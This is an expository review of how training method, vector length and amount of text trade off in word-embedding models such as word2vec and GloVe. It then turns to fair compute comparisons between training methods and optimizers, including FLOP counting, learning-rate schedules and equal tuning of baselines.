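| Training | CBOW | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one pass | 33.6% in 0.3 days | 49.2% in 1 day |
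| Three passes over the same text | 36.1% in 1 day | 53.3% in 3 days |
| One pass over 1.6 billion words | 36.1% in 0.6 days | 53.8% in 2 days |
| One pass, 600 numbers per vector | 36.2% in 0.7 days | 55.5% in 2.5 days |

Repeating the text was the worst use of compute. It took the longest for both CBOW and skip-gram, and it gave skip-gram the smallest gain. New tokens helped more than repeated ones, but three passes over the same text still beat one pass by 2.5 points for CBOW and 4.1 for skip-gram.

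New text and longer vectors helped about equally. For CBOW, the scores differ by a tenth of a point. For skip-gram, doubling the vector length gained 6.3 points for an extra day and a half of training, while doubling the text gained 4.6 points for one extra day. That is 4.2 points per day against 4.6, a difference too small to be meaningful when times are rounded to the half day. A skip-gram model of this size would have been near its compute-optimal split, where a little more compute spent on either text or vector length improves the score by about the same amount.

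### Six billion words on a cluster

For their largest runs, Mikolov and colleagues used Google's distributed training system to train the feedforward network and both simple models on the same 6 billion words of news. A core-day is one processor core working for one day. The core counts are estimates because the machines were also running other jobs.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Core-days | Analogy score |
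|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 100 | 2,520 | 50.8% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 280 | 63.7% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | about 313 | 65.6% |

The simple models scored 13 to 15 points higher than the network with about a ninth to an eighth of the compute. All were trained on the same 6 billion words, so extra text does not explain the gap. The obvious difference is that the simple models' vectors were ten times as long. "Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" reports that a feedforward network with 1,000 numbers per vector would have taken too long to train. Such a network would probably have done much better than the 100-number one, because the network's score was still rising steeply with vector length, from 20.3% with 20 numbers to 43.2% with 50 and 50.8% with 100, all on the same text. Compute limited the network, and training it on more text would have required even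 more.

Skip-gram scored higher than the network even when trained on about an eighth as much text. With 783 million words and about three days on a single processor, it scored 53.3% against the network's 50.8%. Skip-gram was well ahead on questions about facts (50.0% against 34.2%), but the network was ahead on grammar (64.5% against 55.9%). Skip-gram's vectors were also longer, with 300 numbers against the network's 100.

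In the experiment with an 82,000-word vocabulary, all four models trained on the same 320 million words and used vectors of the same length, 640 dimensions.

| Model | Facts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Weighting the two groups by their number of questions gives accuracies of about 57% for skip-gram, 46% for CBOW, 39% for the feedforward network and 24% for the recurrent network. Skip-gram and CBOW, which have no hidden layer, scored higher on equal data and, by the formulas, with a small fraction of the feedforward network's compute. Their advantage on this test did not come from training on more data, which is the slogan's explanation for why simple models win.

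The slogan is therefore a misleading account of the word2vec result. Part of the gain came from an objective that suited the test, especially for facts, as the comparison on equal text shows. Another large part came from more efficient training, which freed compute for vectors ten times as long. More text did improve word2vec, as the phrase experiment and the results on doubled text show, but it was only one possible use of the saved compute.

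Reviewers raised this objection to the second paper, which compared the nearest neighbours of a few rare words, such as "ninjutsu" and "capitulate", in its own vectors and in three older published sets. The new model had trained on about 30 billion words, two to three orders of magnitude more than was typical. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer called the comparison a misrepresentation of past work, because a claim to learn better vectors would require training on the same amount of text. Another called it a bit unfair. Mikolov and his co-authors replied that they had not meant to claim better learning from the same amount of data. They recommended skip-gram to anyone who simply wants the best vectors, on the grounds that its speed lets it train on far more text. That is a sound argument about fixed compute, in which the extra text is a consequence of the method's speed.

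### How much better training could still add

If efficient training explains the result, a method that trains better than word2vec should beat it with the same compute. Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, two researchers at DeepMind, tested this in *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation* while holding nearly everything else fixed. They took a model that, like skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours without a hidden layer, and replaced the tree with noise-contrastive estimation. This method, a close relative of negative sampling, also learns to tell real neighbours from random words, but it takes the known frequencies of the random words into account. Both models trained on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, on one core, for three epochs, with 100 numbers per vector.

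Mnih and Kavukcuoglu's version of skip-gram scored 32.6% on the analogy test after 12.3 hours. Their new method scored 42.2% after 12.2 hours, using ten random words per prediction. The text, vector length and time were the same, so the gain of almost ten points came from the training method. With one random word per prediction, the new method scored 35.9% after 3.1 hours, beating skip-gram in a quarter of the time. Its compute multiplier at skip-gram's level of performance was therefore at least four. However, they had to write the skip-gram program themselves, since no public version existed yet.

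They then trained larger models for longer and switched to AdaGrad, an optimizer that adapts the learning rate for each word. The switch alone raised the score on fact questions by more than ten points when they used 25 random words. After about four days of training on a single core, their best model of this type scored 64.0%. The skip-gram model trained on 6 billion words scored 65.6%, but used about 75 times as much processor time. This comparison is less controlled because one model was trained on Wikipedia and the other on Google's news collection, and an encyclopedia may well contain more of the capitals and currencies that the test covers.

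Mnih and Kavukcuoglu also noticed that their first learning rate schedule produced poor vectors despite low perplexity, so a model can get better at predicting words without learning better representations of them.

Bugs can also look like differences between methods. CBOW had a reputation for producing worse vectors than skip-gram, and the 2013 results seemed to confirm it. *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (İrsoy, Benton and Stratos, 2020) traced much of the gap to a bug in Google's word2vec code and two other popular libraries. CBOW averages the vectors of the context words, so the update to each vector should be divided by the number of context words. The code left out this division, which made the updates too large, especially for wide contexts.

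With the bug fixed, CBOW averaged 68.9 over five tests of word similarity and analogy, against 66.0 for skip-gram and 64.7 for the faulty CBOW, all trained on Wikipedia. At finding the names of people and places in text, the usual faulty CBOW trailed skip-gram by about four points, and the corrected one came within half a point. Skip-gram took 3.3 times as long to train. The corrected CBOW benefited from some tuning because İrsoy and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for it but kept the default for skip-gram.

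It is unknown whether the unreleased program behind the 2013 tables had the same bug. If it did, CBOW's scores there are too low, and CBOW beat the feedforward network despite the bug. The equal-compute comparison of vector lengths would be less affected because it compares CBOW only with CBOW, though the bug may not have hurt all lengths equally.

### A test that skip-gram lost

In the first paper, Mikolov and colleagues tested skip-gram on the Microsoft Sentence Completion Challenge as well as on analogies. The challenge has 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five plausible candidates, so guessing would score 20%. They trained skip-gram with 640 numbers per vector on the 50 million words of text supplied with the challenge. They then put each candidate into the gap, used it to predict the surrounding words and chose the candidate with the best total score.

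Skip-gram scored 48.0%, slightly below the 49% of an older method that compares words by their patterns of co-occurrence in documents. A combination of recurrent networks held the record at 55.4%, or 77 more correct sentences than skip-gram. A weighted mix of skip-gram and the recurrent networks set a new record of 58.9%, so skip-gram had captured information that the networks had not.

The sentence-completion result is evidence against treating the analogy scores as a general ranking. The recurrent network's vectors were by far the worst at analogies, yet recurrent networks did much better at choosing a word that fits a sentence, where word order and wording matter. The sentence-completion challenge also came with a fixed and fairly small amount of text, so skip-gram's speed was of little use.

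The result does not show that a hidden layer is necessary, though. Mnih and Kavukcuoglu's model, which has none, scored 55.5% on the challenge after training on 47 million words of the same standard material. It scored 51.0% with 100 numbers per vector and 55.2% with 300. The model predicts neighbouring words, as skip-gram does, so most of skip-gram's deficit probably came from how it was trained.

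The best split between text and vector length also depends on the test. In *How to Generate a Good Word Embedding?*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2015) trained CBOW, skip-gram, the feedforward network and several models of intermediate complexity on the same collections of text, which ranged from 10 million to 2.8 billion words, and tested them on eight tasks. Longer vectors did better on tasks that examine the vectors directly, such as analogies and synonyms. When the vectors served as input to another system, such as one that labels parts of speech, 50 numbers were enough. Vectors of 50 numbers came last at every budget in the equal-compute grid, but only on analogies. A team that wanted word vectors as input for a tagger could have kept them short and put nearly all its compute into text.

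Lai and colleagues also found that simple models were good enough in most cases, and that complex models needed a larger collection of text to outperform them. This is the opposite of the usual claim that simple models are the ones that need a lot of data. The text's subject mattered more than its size, so they advised choosing text from the right domain first and then looking for more of it.

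## The case for better training: word2vec, GloVe and counting methods compared

The word2vec results did not separate the effects of method, vector length and text. Between 2013 and 2015, several groups ran cleaner comparisons by training competing methods on the same text. Changing the method or its settings often affected the scores as much as training on several times more text did.

These results support the view that a team with a fixed compute budget should get its training method right before adding more text. On this view, a crude method extracts only part of the information a collection of text contains about its words. Extra text also uses more compute in every training run, whereas a better formula or setting, once found, usually takes little extra compute to reuse.

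### Word vectors from a table of counts

The traditional way to make word vectors is to count. Researchers build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word, and each cell records how often the two occurred within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

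PMI(w, c) = log( #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) )

Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurred with context word c, #(w) and #(c) are their total counts, and |D| is the number of pairs in the text. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 involve "ice" and 2,000 involve "cold". By chance, we would expect the two words to occur together twice. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.

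PMI is minus infinity for any pair that never occurred, so researchers commonly use positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces all negative values with zero. PMI also inflates the scores of rare words. A misspelling that occurs once in the text, next to "ice", gets a PMI of log 1,000, or 6.9, more than twice the value for "cold".

Each row of the PPMI table is a very long word vector, with one number for every context word. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique, compresses each row to a few hundred numbers while preserving as much of the table as possible.

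Word2vec never builds such a table. But Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling works towards nearly the same table. Take one pair of words and let x be the dot product of their vectors. During training the pair turns up #(w, c) times as real neighbours and, with k random words per prediction, about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times as a random pairing. The part of the objective that depends on this pair is

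#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × log σ(−x)

The first term pushes x up and the second pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where they balance:

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example with "ice" and "cold" and five random words, the pair occurs 40 times in the real data and about 10 times at random. These balance at x = log 4, which is the pair's PMI, log 20, minus log 5. Skip-gram therefore factorizes the PMI table, shifted by a constant, without computing the table explicitly, and it learns from the same information as the counting methods.

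The result holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell independently. When they are shorter, skip-gram gives errors on frequent pairs more weight than errors on rare ones, while SVD weights all cells equally. On 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg found that a PPMI table came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of skip-gram's objective, while skip-gram with 1,000 numbers per vector missed it by 7.4%. Yet skip-gram scored 62.7% on a set of grammatical analogies, against 46.6% for the best PPMI table. On the word2vec analogy test, the PPMI table scored 65.5% and skip-gram 61.9%.

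### GloVe and the effect of seven times more text

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, set out to combine the efficiency of counting with word2vec's strength on analogies. They started from ratios of probabilities. In their 6-billion-token collection, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam", and "water" is about equally likely near both. Their method looks for vectors whose differences reproduce the logarithms of such ratios. It does this by fitting, for every pair that occurred,

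w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ log X_ij

where X_ij is the count for the pair, w_i and c_j are the two words' vectors, and b_i and b_j are adjustments for how common each word is. Training minimises the squared errors, with a weight on each pair of (X/100)^0.75, up to a maximum of 1. A pair that occurred 100 times or more gets full weight, and a pair that occurred once gets about 0.03.

GloVe reads the text only once, to build a table counting how often words occur near each other. Training then passes over only the filled cells of that table, which is much faster, according to Stanford NLP's project page. For 6 billion tokens, counting took 85 minutes on a single thread, and each training pass with 300 numbers per vector took 14 minutes on 32 cores. Pennington and colleagues estimated that the number of filled cells grows as the amount of text to the power 0.8, so ten times more text means about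 6.3 times as many cells.

"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" also compares GloVe with word2vec at equal training time. Both used the same 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, the same vocabulary of 400,000 words, vectors of 300 numbers and a window of ten words on each side. On the analogy test, GloVe scored higher than CBOW for training times up to about 6 hours, and higher than skip-gram for times up to about 24 hours.

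GloVe and word2vec had equal training time but used it differently. Word2vec's program made only one pass over the text at the time, so Pennington and colleagues lengthened its training by adding random words to each prediction. Its scores fell beyond about ten random words. GloVe used its extra time for further passes, up to 100 for vectors of this length. Lai and colleagues later found that more than one pass improved word vectors by a large margin, whatever the task or collection, and warned that the early word2vec program may have lost performance by stopping after one. The comparison therefore shows that GloVe beat the word2vec program available in 2014, but it is weaker evidence that GloVe's objective is better.

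The analogy scores for 300-number vectors allow a direct comparison between changing the method and changing the amount of text.

| Method | 6 billion tokens | 42 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of raw counts | 7.3% | not reported |
| SVD of square roots of counts | 42.1% | not reported |
| SVD of logarithms of counts | 60.1% | 49.2% |
| CBOW | 65.7% | not reported |
| Skip-gram | 69.1% | not reported |
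| GloVe | 71.7% | 75.0% |

Taking the logarithm of the counts before the SVD added 53 points with almost no extra computation. Korchinski and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, and every shared attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together. In this model, the logarithm turns the products into sums, so the table needs only one dimension per attribute. The raw counts also contain many dimensions for combinations of attributes, which interfere with the analogies.

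Raw counts were not a realistic alternative, though, so 53 points overstates the gain from better methods. The gap between the good methods is small. GloVe beat skip-gram by 2.6 points on the same text, slightly less than the 3.3 points GloVe gained from training on seven times as much text. The extra text may not account for all 3.3 points, because the vocabulary also grew from 400,000 to about 2 million words.

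The SVD of logarithms lost almost 11 points on analogies when given more text. Pennington and colleagues took this as evidence for their weighting scheme, since SVD gives rare, noisy pairs the same weight as common ones. But the SVD vectors improved with the larger collection on four out of five tests that compare them with people's ratings of word similarity.

The source of the text mattered as well as the amount. GloVe's accuracy on factual questions was 80.8% after training on 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but only 77.4% when 4.3 billion tokens of news were added. Models trained on Wikipedia alone also did better on these questions than models trained on the larger news collection alone. Many of the questions are about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly. Grammar scores, however, rose with every increase in text. Lai and colleagues found that CBOW also did better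 on factual analogies after training on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia than on 1.2 billion tokens of the New York Times.

*A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) extends the comparison to much more text by training GloVe, with its method unchanged, on two newer collections. One has 11.9 billion tokens, but only about 7.5 billion if the news portion, which was included twice, is counted once. The other has 220 billion tokens of web pages, Reddit posts and books. With 300 numbers per vector, the 2014 vectors scored 71.7% on the word2vec analogies, and the new ones scored 71.8% and 70.8%. The new vectors did worse on all three similarity tests but better at finding names in recent text. On worldwide news articles from 2023, the vectors from 220 billion tokens scored 86.2, against 84.5 for the old ones, which had no entry for "covid".

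The flat scores are weaker evidence against the data-first view than they appear, because the vectors stayed at 300 dimensions while the text grew more than thirtyfold. In the word2vec grid, too, short vectors soon stopped benefiting from extra text. The 220 billion tokens were also a different mixture, about a third of it Reddit, so the scores do not isolate the effect of corpus size.

### Giving every method the same settings

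By 2014, many researchers believed that methods that predict words outperform methods that count them. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), Levy, Goldberg and Dagan argued that this belief rested on unequal comparisons. In a systematic study, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski had used the recommended settings for word2vec but basic ones for the counting methods. Several of word2vec's settings hardly appeared in its papers, and readers treated them as part of the algorithm.

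Levy and colleagues carried these settings over to the counting methods. Subsampling and the extra weight on close neighbours apply when collecting pairs, so any method can use them. The number of random words, k, translates into subtracting log k from the PMI. Word2vec also draws its random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75. For PMI, the equivalent is raising the context counts to that power, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another counts as only 1,000 times as common. Rare context words then look less surprising, which lowers their inflated scores. This change raised PPMI's results by more than 3 points per task on average.

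They adopted GloVe's method of adding a word's two vectors together, and they tested SVD without the textbook step of scaling each dimension by its importance. Dropping that step improved the average similarity score by 6 to 10 points, depending on the window size. The scaling was among the main reasons SVD had done badly in the 2014 study.

Levy and colleagues used PPMI, SVD, skip-gram and GloVe to produce 672 sets of word vectors with different settings, all from the same 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They scored the vectors on six similarity tests and two analogy tests. A similarity score is the rank correlation between people's ratings of word pairs and the closeness of the vectors, here multiplied by 100. Choosing the best settings for each method and test raised scores by more than 6 points on average over the basic settings, and by up to 15.7 points.

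No method was consistently best once all were tuned. SVD led on some similarity tests and skip-gram on others. Skip-gram and GloVe were clearly ahead only on grammatical analogies, where skip-gram scored 64.5% and PPMI 53.5%.

GloVe's advantage over skip-gram also disappeared. Skip-gram scored higher on all eight tests, though the two were practically tied, at 71.4% to 71.2%, on the word2vec analogies, the test used in GloVe's original comparison. Unlike in that 2014 comparison, both methods could add each word's two vectors together. Skip-gram was also tuned more extensively. Levy and colleagues tried 144 combinations of settings for it and 24 for GloVe, because two of the settings do not apply to GloVe.

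The average gain of 6 points is relative to a deliberately plain starting point. People who downloaded word2vec already had most of the good settings. At the same window size, skip-gram's best settings beat the recommended ones by an average of 4.6 points across the eight tests.

### Tuning against more text

Levy and colleagues also directly compared tuning with adding data. They trained skip-gram on 10.5 billion words, seven times the size of their Wikipedia collection, using 16 combinations of settings and a fixed window of ten words. The table compares the results with those of the wider search on Wikipedia.

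| Test | 1.5 billion words, window of 10 | 1.5 billion words, best window | 10.5 billion words, window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim, similar words | 79.4 | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| WordSim, related words | 70.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| MEN | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Mechanical Turk | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| Rare words | 28.1 | 45.4 | 45.1 |
| SimLex | 42.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 |
| Word2vec analogies | 71.0 | 71.4 | 75.8 |
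| Grammatical analogies | 55.7 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

At the same window size, the wider search on less text scored higher on three of the six similarity tests, while training on more text scored higher on the other three and on both analogy tests. When the window size could also vary, the smaller collection scored higher on a fourth similarity test, rare words, by 0.3 points.

The case for more text is stronger when judged by the size of the wins than by their number. Tuning won by less than 3 points each time, and two of its wins came on WordSim, which has only 353 word pairs. More text won the analogy tests by 4.4 and 8.4 points, even against the best window. However, the large collection also included other kinds of text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of source.

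Both models were tuned. At a window of ten, the Wikipedia search covered 48 combinations. These included the 16 tried on the larger corpus and added settings with more random words and a window without extra weight on close neighbours. If compute is proportional to the words processed, the neighbours predicted per word and the output vectors per prediction, the 48 small runs needed about 1.2 times as much as the 16 large ones. The comparison is therefore close to a fixed-compute test, though by accident. The two approaches did about equally well on similarity, and more text did better on analogies.

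A change of training method has produced larger savings than a search over settings. Mnih and Kavukcuoglu nearly matched Google's skip-gram with a small fraction of the processor time, and they got a similar result for CBOW. Their counterpart to CBOW scored 64.1% on the analogy test after training for three days on one core with 1.5 billion words. Google's CBOW scored 63.7% after two days on 140 cores with 6 billion words, about 93 times the processor time. Two points of the 64.1% came from joining each word's two vectors, which took no extra training. Their model led only on questions about facts, where training on Wikipedia helps, and trailed by 1.8 points on grammar. Near-equal scores with so much less processor time are still strong evidence that Google's cluster runs were far from efficient.

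### Objections to the tuning results

Choosing settings by their test scores makes any method look better than it is. Levy and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise, choosing settings on one half of each test and scoring them on the other. Scores were only about 1 point lower on average, so most of the gain did not come from choosing settings on the test questions.

But the two halves come from the same benchmark, so the check provides little evidence about other tasks. Many settings helped on one test and hurt on another. Adding the two vectors improved GloVe's score for related words by 4.7 points but cut its score on grammatical analogies by 8.9. Subsampling improved skip-gram's score for related words but lowered its score on the same analogies by 5.4 points. A team that wants one set of vectors for many uses therefore cannot get all these gains at once. Levy and colleagues found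 that only smoothing the context counts was safe to apply everywhere.

The best method also depends on how much text there is. In *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, Sahlgren and Lenci (2016) trained counting methods and word2vec on 1 million to 1 billion words of British web text. On the MEN similarity test, PPMI beat skip-gram by 39.8 to 26.6 with 10 million words, and skip-gram beat PPMI by 67.0 to 53.0 with a billion. An SVD variant that discards the 200 strongest dimensions did best overall at 10 and 100 million words. They had to cut their tables to 50,000 context words to make the SVD feasible, and noted that this hurt its results at a billion words. Still, a team that picked its method on a small sample would have picked the wrong one for the full collection, much as Banko and Brill had warned.

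Finally, tuning is practical only if each run takes little compute. On the 10.5 billion words, skip-gram took about half a day per combination of settings. GloVe took several days for a single run, and the counting methods needed too much memory for Levy and colleagues to run them. They recommended skip-gram as a robust baseline partly because it was the fastest to train. The speed that let Google train on more text also made it practical to search over settings. Trying 16 combinations with the feedforward network from the word2vec paper would have taken more than 40,000 core-days.

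## How to compare compute budgets fairly

GloVe beat skip-gram when both had the same training time, but lost its lead when researchers tuned both on the same text. Each comparison left something unequal. Anyone who compares methods at fixed compute has to decide what the budget measures and which work to count toward it.

### Operations, chip-hours, time and money

Suppose a training run needs 6 × 10^18 operations, and the chip can do at most 10^15 a second. Programs rarely reach that peak. The run takes about 4.2 hours at 40% of peak and 8.3 hours at 20%. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $8 at 40% and $17 at 20%. Ten chips might finish in a tenth of the time, but they would use at least as many chip-hours (one chip running for an hour, the modern counterpart of the core-day). Of these measures, only the number of operations stays the same when someone changes the hardware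 or rewrites the program.

Researchers like FLOPs because they are a stable measure. But according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), they leave out the time a program spends fetching numbers from memory and sending them between chips. Two methods with equal FLOPs can therefore run at very different speeds.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) collects cases where the choice of efficiency measure changes how models rank. Among the image classifiers compared, EfficientNets, a family produced by an automated search for low FLOPs, had the best accuracy for a given number of FLOPs or parameters. Swin Transformers had the best accuracy for a given speed on a V100 chip.

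Parameter counts were the worst measure of compute. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In one example, a model with patches 8 pixels wide has 86.5 million parameters and needs 78.5 billion FLOPs per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters but needs only 0.93 billion FLOPs, about 1/84 as many.

Those figures describe finished models, but training has the same problem. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, which takes extra matrix multiplications at every step. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained two small language models with each optimizer on one A100 chip. At equal data, Muon's validation loss, averaged over the run, was 3.3% and 4.5% lower than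 AdamW's. At equal time, AdamW's was 7.0% and 3.4% lower than Muon's, because Muon processed tokens at 38% and 47% of AdamW's speed. On two image models, Muon did better than AdamW at both equal data and equal time.

Much of that slowness comes from the implementation and the small size of the models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a good implementation cut the extra computation per step to under 10%. Faster code can change a ranking by time but not a ranking by tokens, which leaves out the extra computation that users still have to run.

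### Where C = 6ND comes from

Most of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, consists of weight matrices. We can follow one token through a single matrix with n weights.

1. To compute its output, the layer multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the result to a running total. That takes 2n operations.
2. Earlier layers can only learn if they know how the loss would change with this layer's inputs. Working that out takes another 2n.
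3. The layer also needs to know how the loss would change with its own weights, which takes 2n more.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, counts 6n training operations per token for a matrix with n parameters. Summing over all the matrices gives 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so training on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate and also gave a formula for N, which is about 12 × L × d² for a standard transformer with L layers of width d. In each layer, four d × d matrices handle attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, and two d × 4d matrices make up the rest.

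The formula leaves out several things, including attention's comparisons of each token with the tokens before it, which use no weights and so aren't counted in N. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives that these comparisons take 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text the model reads at once. As a fraction of 6N, this is S/(12d), which comes to 11% for a width of 768 and a length of 1,024 tokens, and 67% for a width of 4,096 and a length of 32,768.

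Kaplan and colleagues also left the vocabulary out of N, although scoring every possible next token takes computation. In a model with 12 layers of width 768 and their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the scoring matrix has 38.6 million weights and the layers have 85 million, so including the matrix raises the count by about 45%. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, it adds only 3%. The convention is least accurate for small models, on which researchers can run the most careful experiments.

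Some programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. This adds 2N operations per token and raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, as in the operation count of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

The details of the count matter less if everyone counts the same way. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) defined model size in six ways, with and without attention and the vocabulary matrices, and got a reasonable scaling law with each. The formula misleads when the methods differ in what it omits, for example when one processes much longer texts than the other.

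### A schedule that ends with the budget

Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards zero by the last step, and models tend to reach their best performance only then. A run stopped halfway therefore does worse than a run planned to be half as long.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) explain in *No Train No Gain* how comparing methods partway through a learning-rate schedule creates false speed-ups. Suppose a baseline and a new method both train for 100,000 steps and end up equally good, but the new method takes 18 hours and the baseline 24. At hour 18 the new method is far ahead because the baseline is only three quarters of the way through its schedule. Had the baseline's schedule ended at hour 18, it might have done just as well. They recommend scheduling the decrease in learning rate in the same unit used to measure the budget, and comparing results only at the end.

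The equal-time comparison of Muon and AdamW breaks this rule. Both optimizers had schedules of 5,000 steps. On the language models, Muon had taken fewer than half of its steps when AdamW finished, and its learning rate was still above half its peak. Muon would probably have done better with a schedule planned for AdamW's running time, so AdamW's lead is weak evidence that it is better at equal time.

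Kaddour and colleagues followed their own rule in a test of six methods that promised faster training:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow network, copies its layers to make a deeper one, and continues.
- Layer dropping skips some layers at random.
- Selective backprop reads a large batch and trains mainly on the examples with the highest loss.
- RHO loss also selects examples, but compares each loss with that of a small helper model, to avoid examples that are mislabelled or impossible to learn.
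- Lion and Sophia are optimizers. Sophia's developers had reported twice AdamW's speed.

Kaddour and colleagues compared methods at budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single chip. To make the hours comparable between machines, they multiplied the number of steps by the time per step on one reference machine. They tuned each method's settings and used AdamW with a fully decayed learning rate as the baseline. The table gives a 120-million-parameter BERT model's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and a T5 model's scores on a set of instruction-following tests. Both models are transformers.

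| Method | BERT, 6 hours | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | not tested | not tested |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

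Very little of the promised speed-up remained. Layer stacking helped T5 a lot at 6 hours, but the gain was gone at 24. On BERT, its lead over the baseline at 24 hours was about the size of the baseline's variation between runs. The two optimizers did clearly worse than the baseline on these tests, though they roughly matched it on a harder set, SuperGLUE.

Methods that select training examples use compute to choose them. With the settings Kaddour and colleagues used, this raised training time to 1.7 times the baseline's for selective backprop and 5.3 times for RHO loss. They therefore also ran a comparison that did not count selection time. After 12 hours, RHO loss reached a validation loss of 2.19 against the baseline's 2.21 but scored lower on GLUE. Selective backprop had a slightly higher loss than the baseline, so selection time was not the main problem.

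These runs lasted at most a day on one chip, so they can't rule out gains in longer training. In later tests, some newer optimizers helped, though by much less than their developers reported.

### Equal tuning for the old method and the new

Wen and colleagues found that many papers on new optimizers had compared them with AdamW at a poor learning rate from a widely copied recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Many of those papers had reported that their new optimizers were about twice as fast as AdamW.

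They then tuned eleven optimizers separately, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay (a small shrinking of the weights at each step) was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the limit was about 1.1 times for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also reports an advantage of about 10% for Muon at that size, and 20% to 30% for a variant called Hyperball.

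Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one reported gain came from unequal tuning. The method weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the baseline needed 1.52 times as much compute as the new version. After Xin tuned both, the ratio was 1.03. The remaining gain appeared with all four random seeds at the smallest model size, so it is probably real. The share of the original advantage that remained after tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters grew eightfold. That trend comes from only three model sizes, two of them tested with a single seed, and the largest had only 15 million active parameters.

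The amount of tuning can also change which method is the better choice. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer. A single combination picked at random was on average 13.7% worse than the best one for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both gaps fell below 1%. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise found, using the AlgoPerf benchmark on fixed hardware, that Muon gains more than some other methods from separate tuning for each task.

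Unequal tuning can also put a new optimizer at a disadvantage. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time, later records rely on settings that people chose for Muon. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes this problem in its own comparison, where a new optimizer has to compete under those settings. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a strong AdamW baseline needs tuning of nine groups of settings, including warmup length and batch size, and both optimizers should get comparable tuning effort.

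### Failed and exploratory runs

Most published comparisons count only the final runs, which are a small part of the compute developers use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the total for one family of language models. Development, including searches for settings, failed runs and trials of data mixtures, took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. For pretraining alone, the share was 68.5%. The paper also cites an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies.

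*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs for the speech model Moshi used between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and training phase. Failed runs and ablations (runs that remove one ingredient to see what it contributes) each used about a tenth of development compute.

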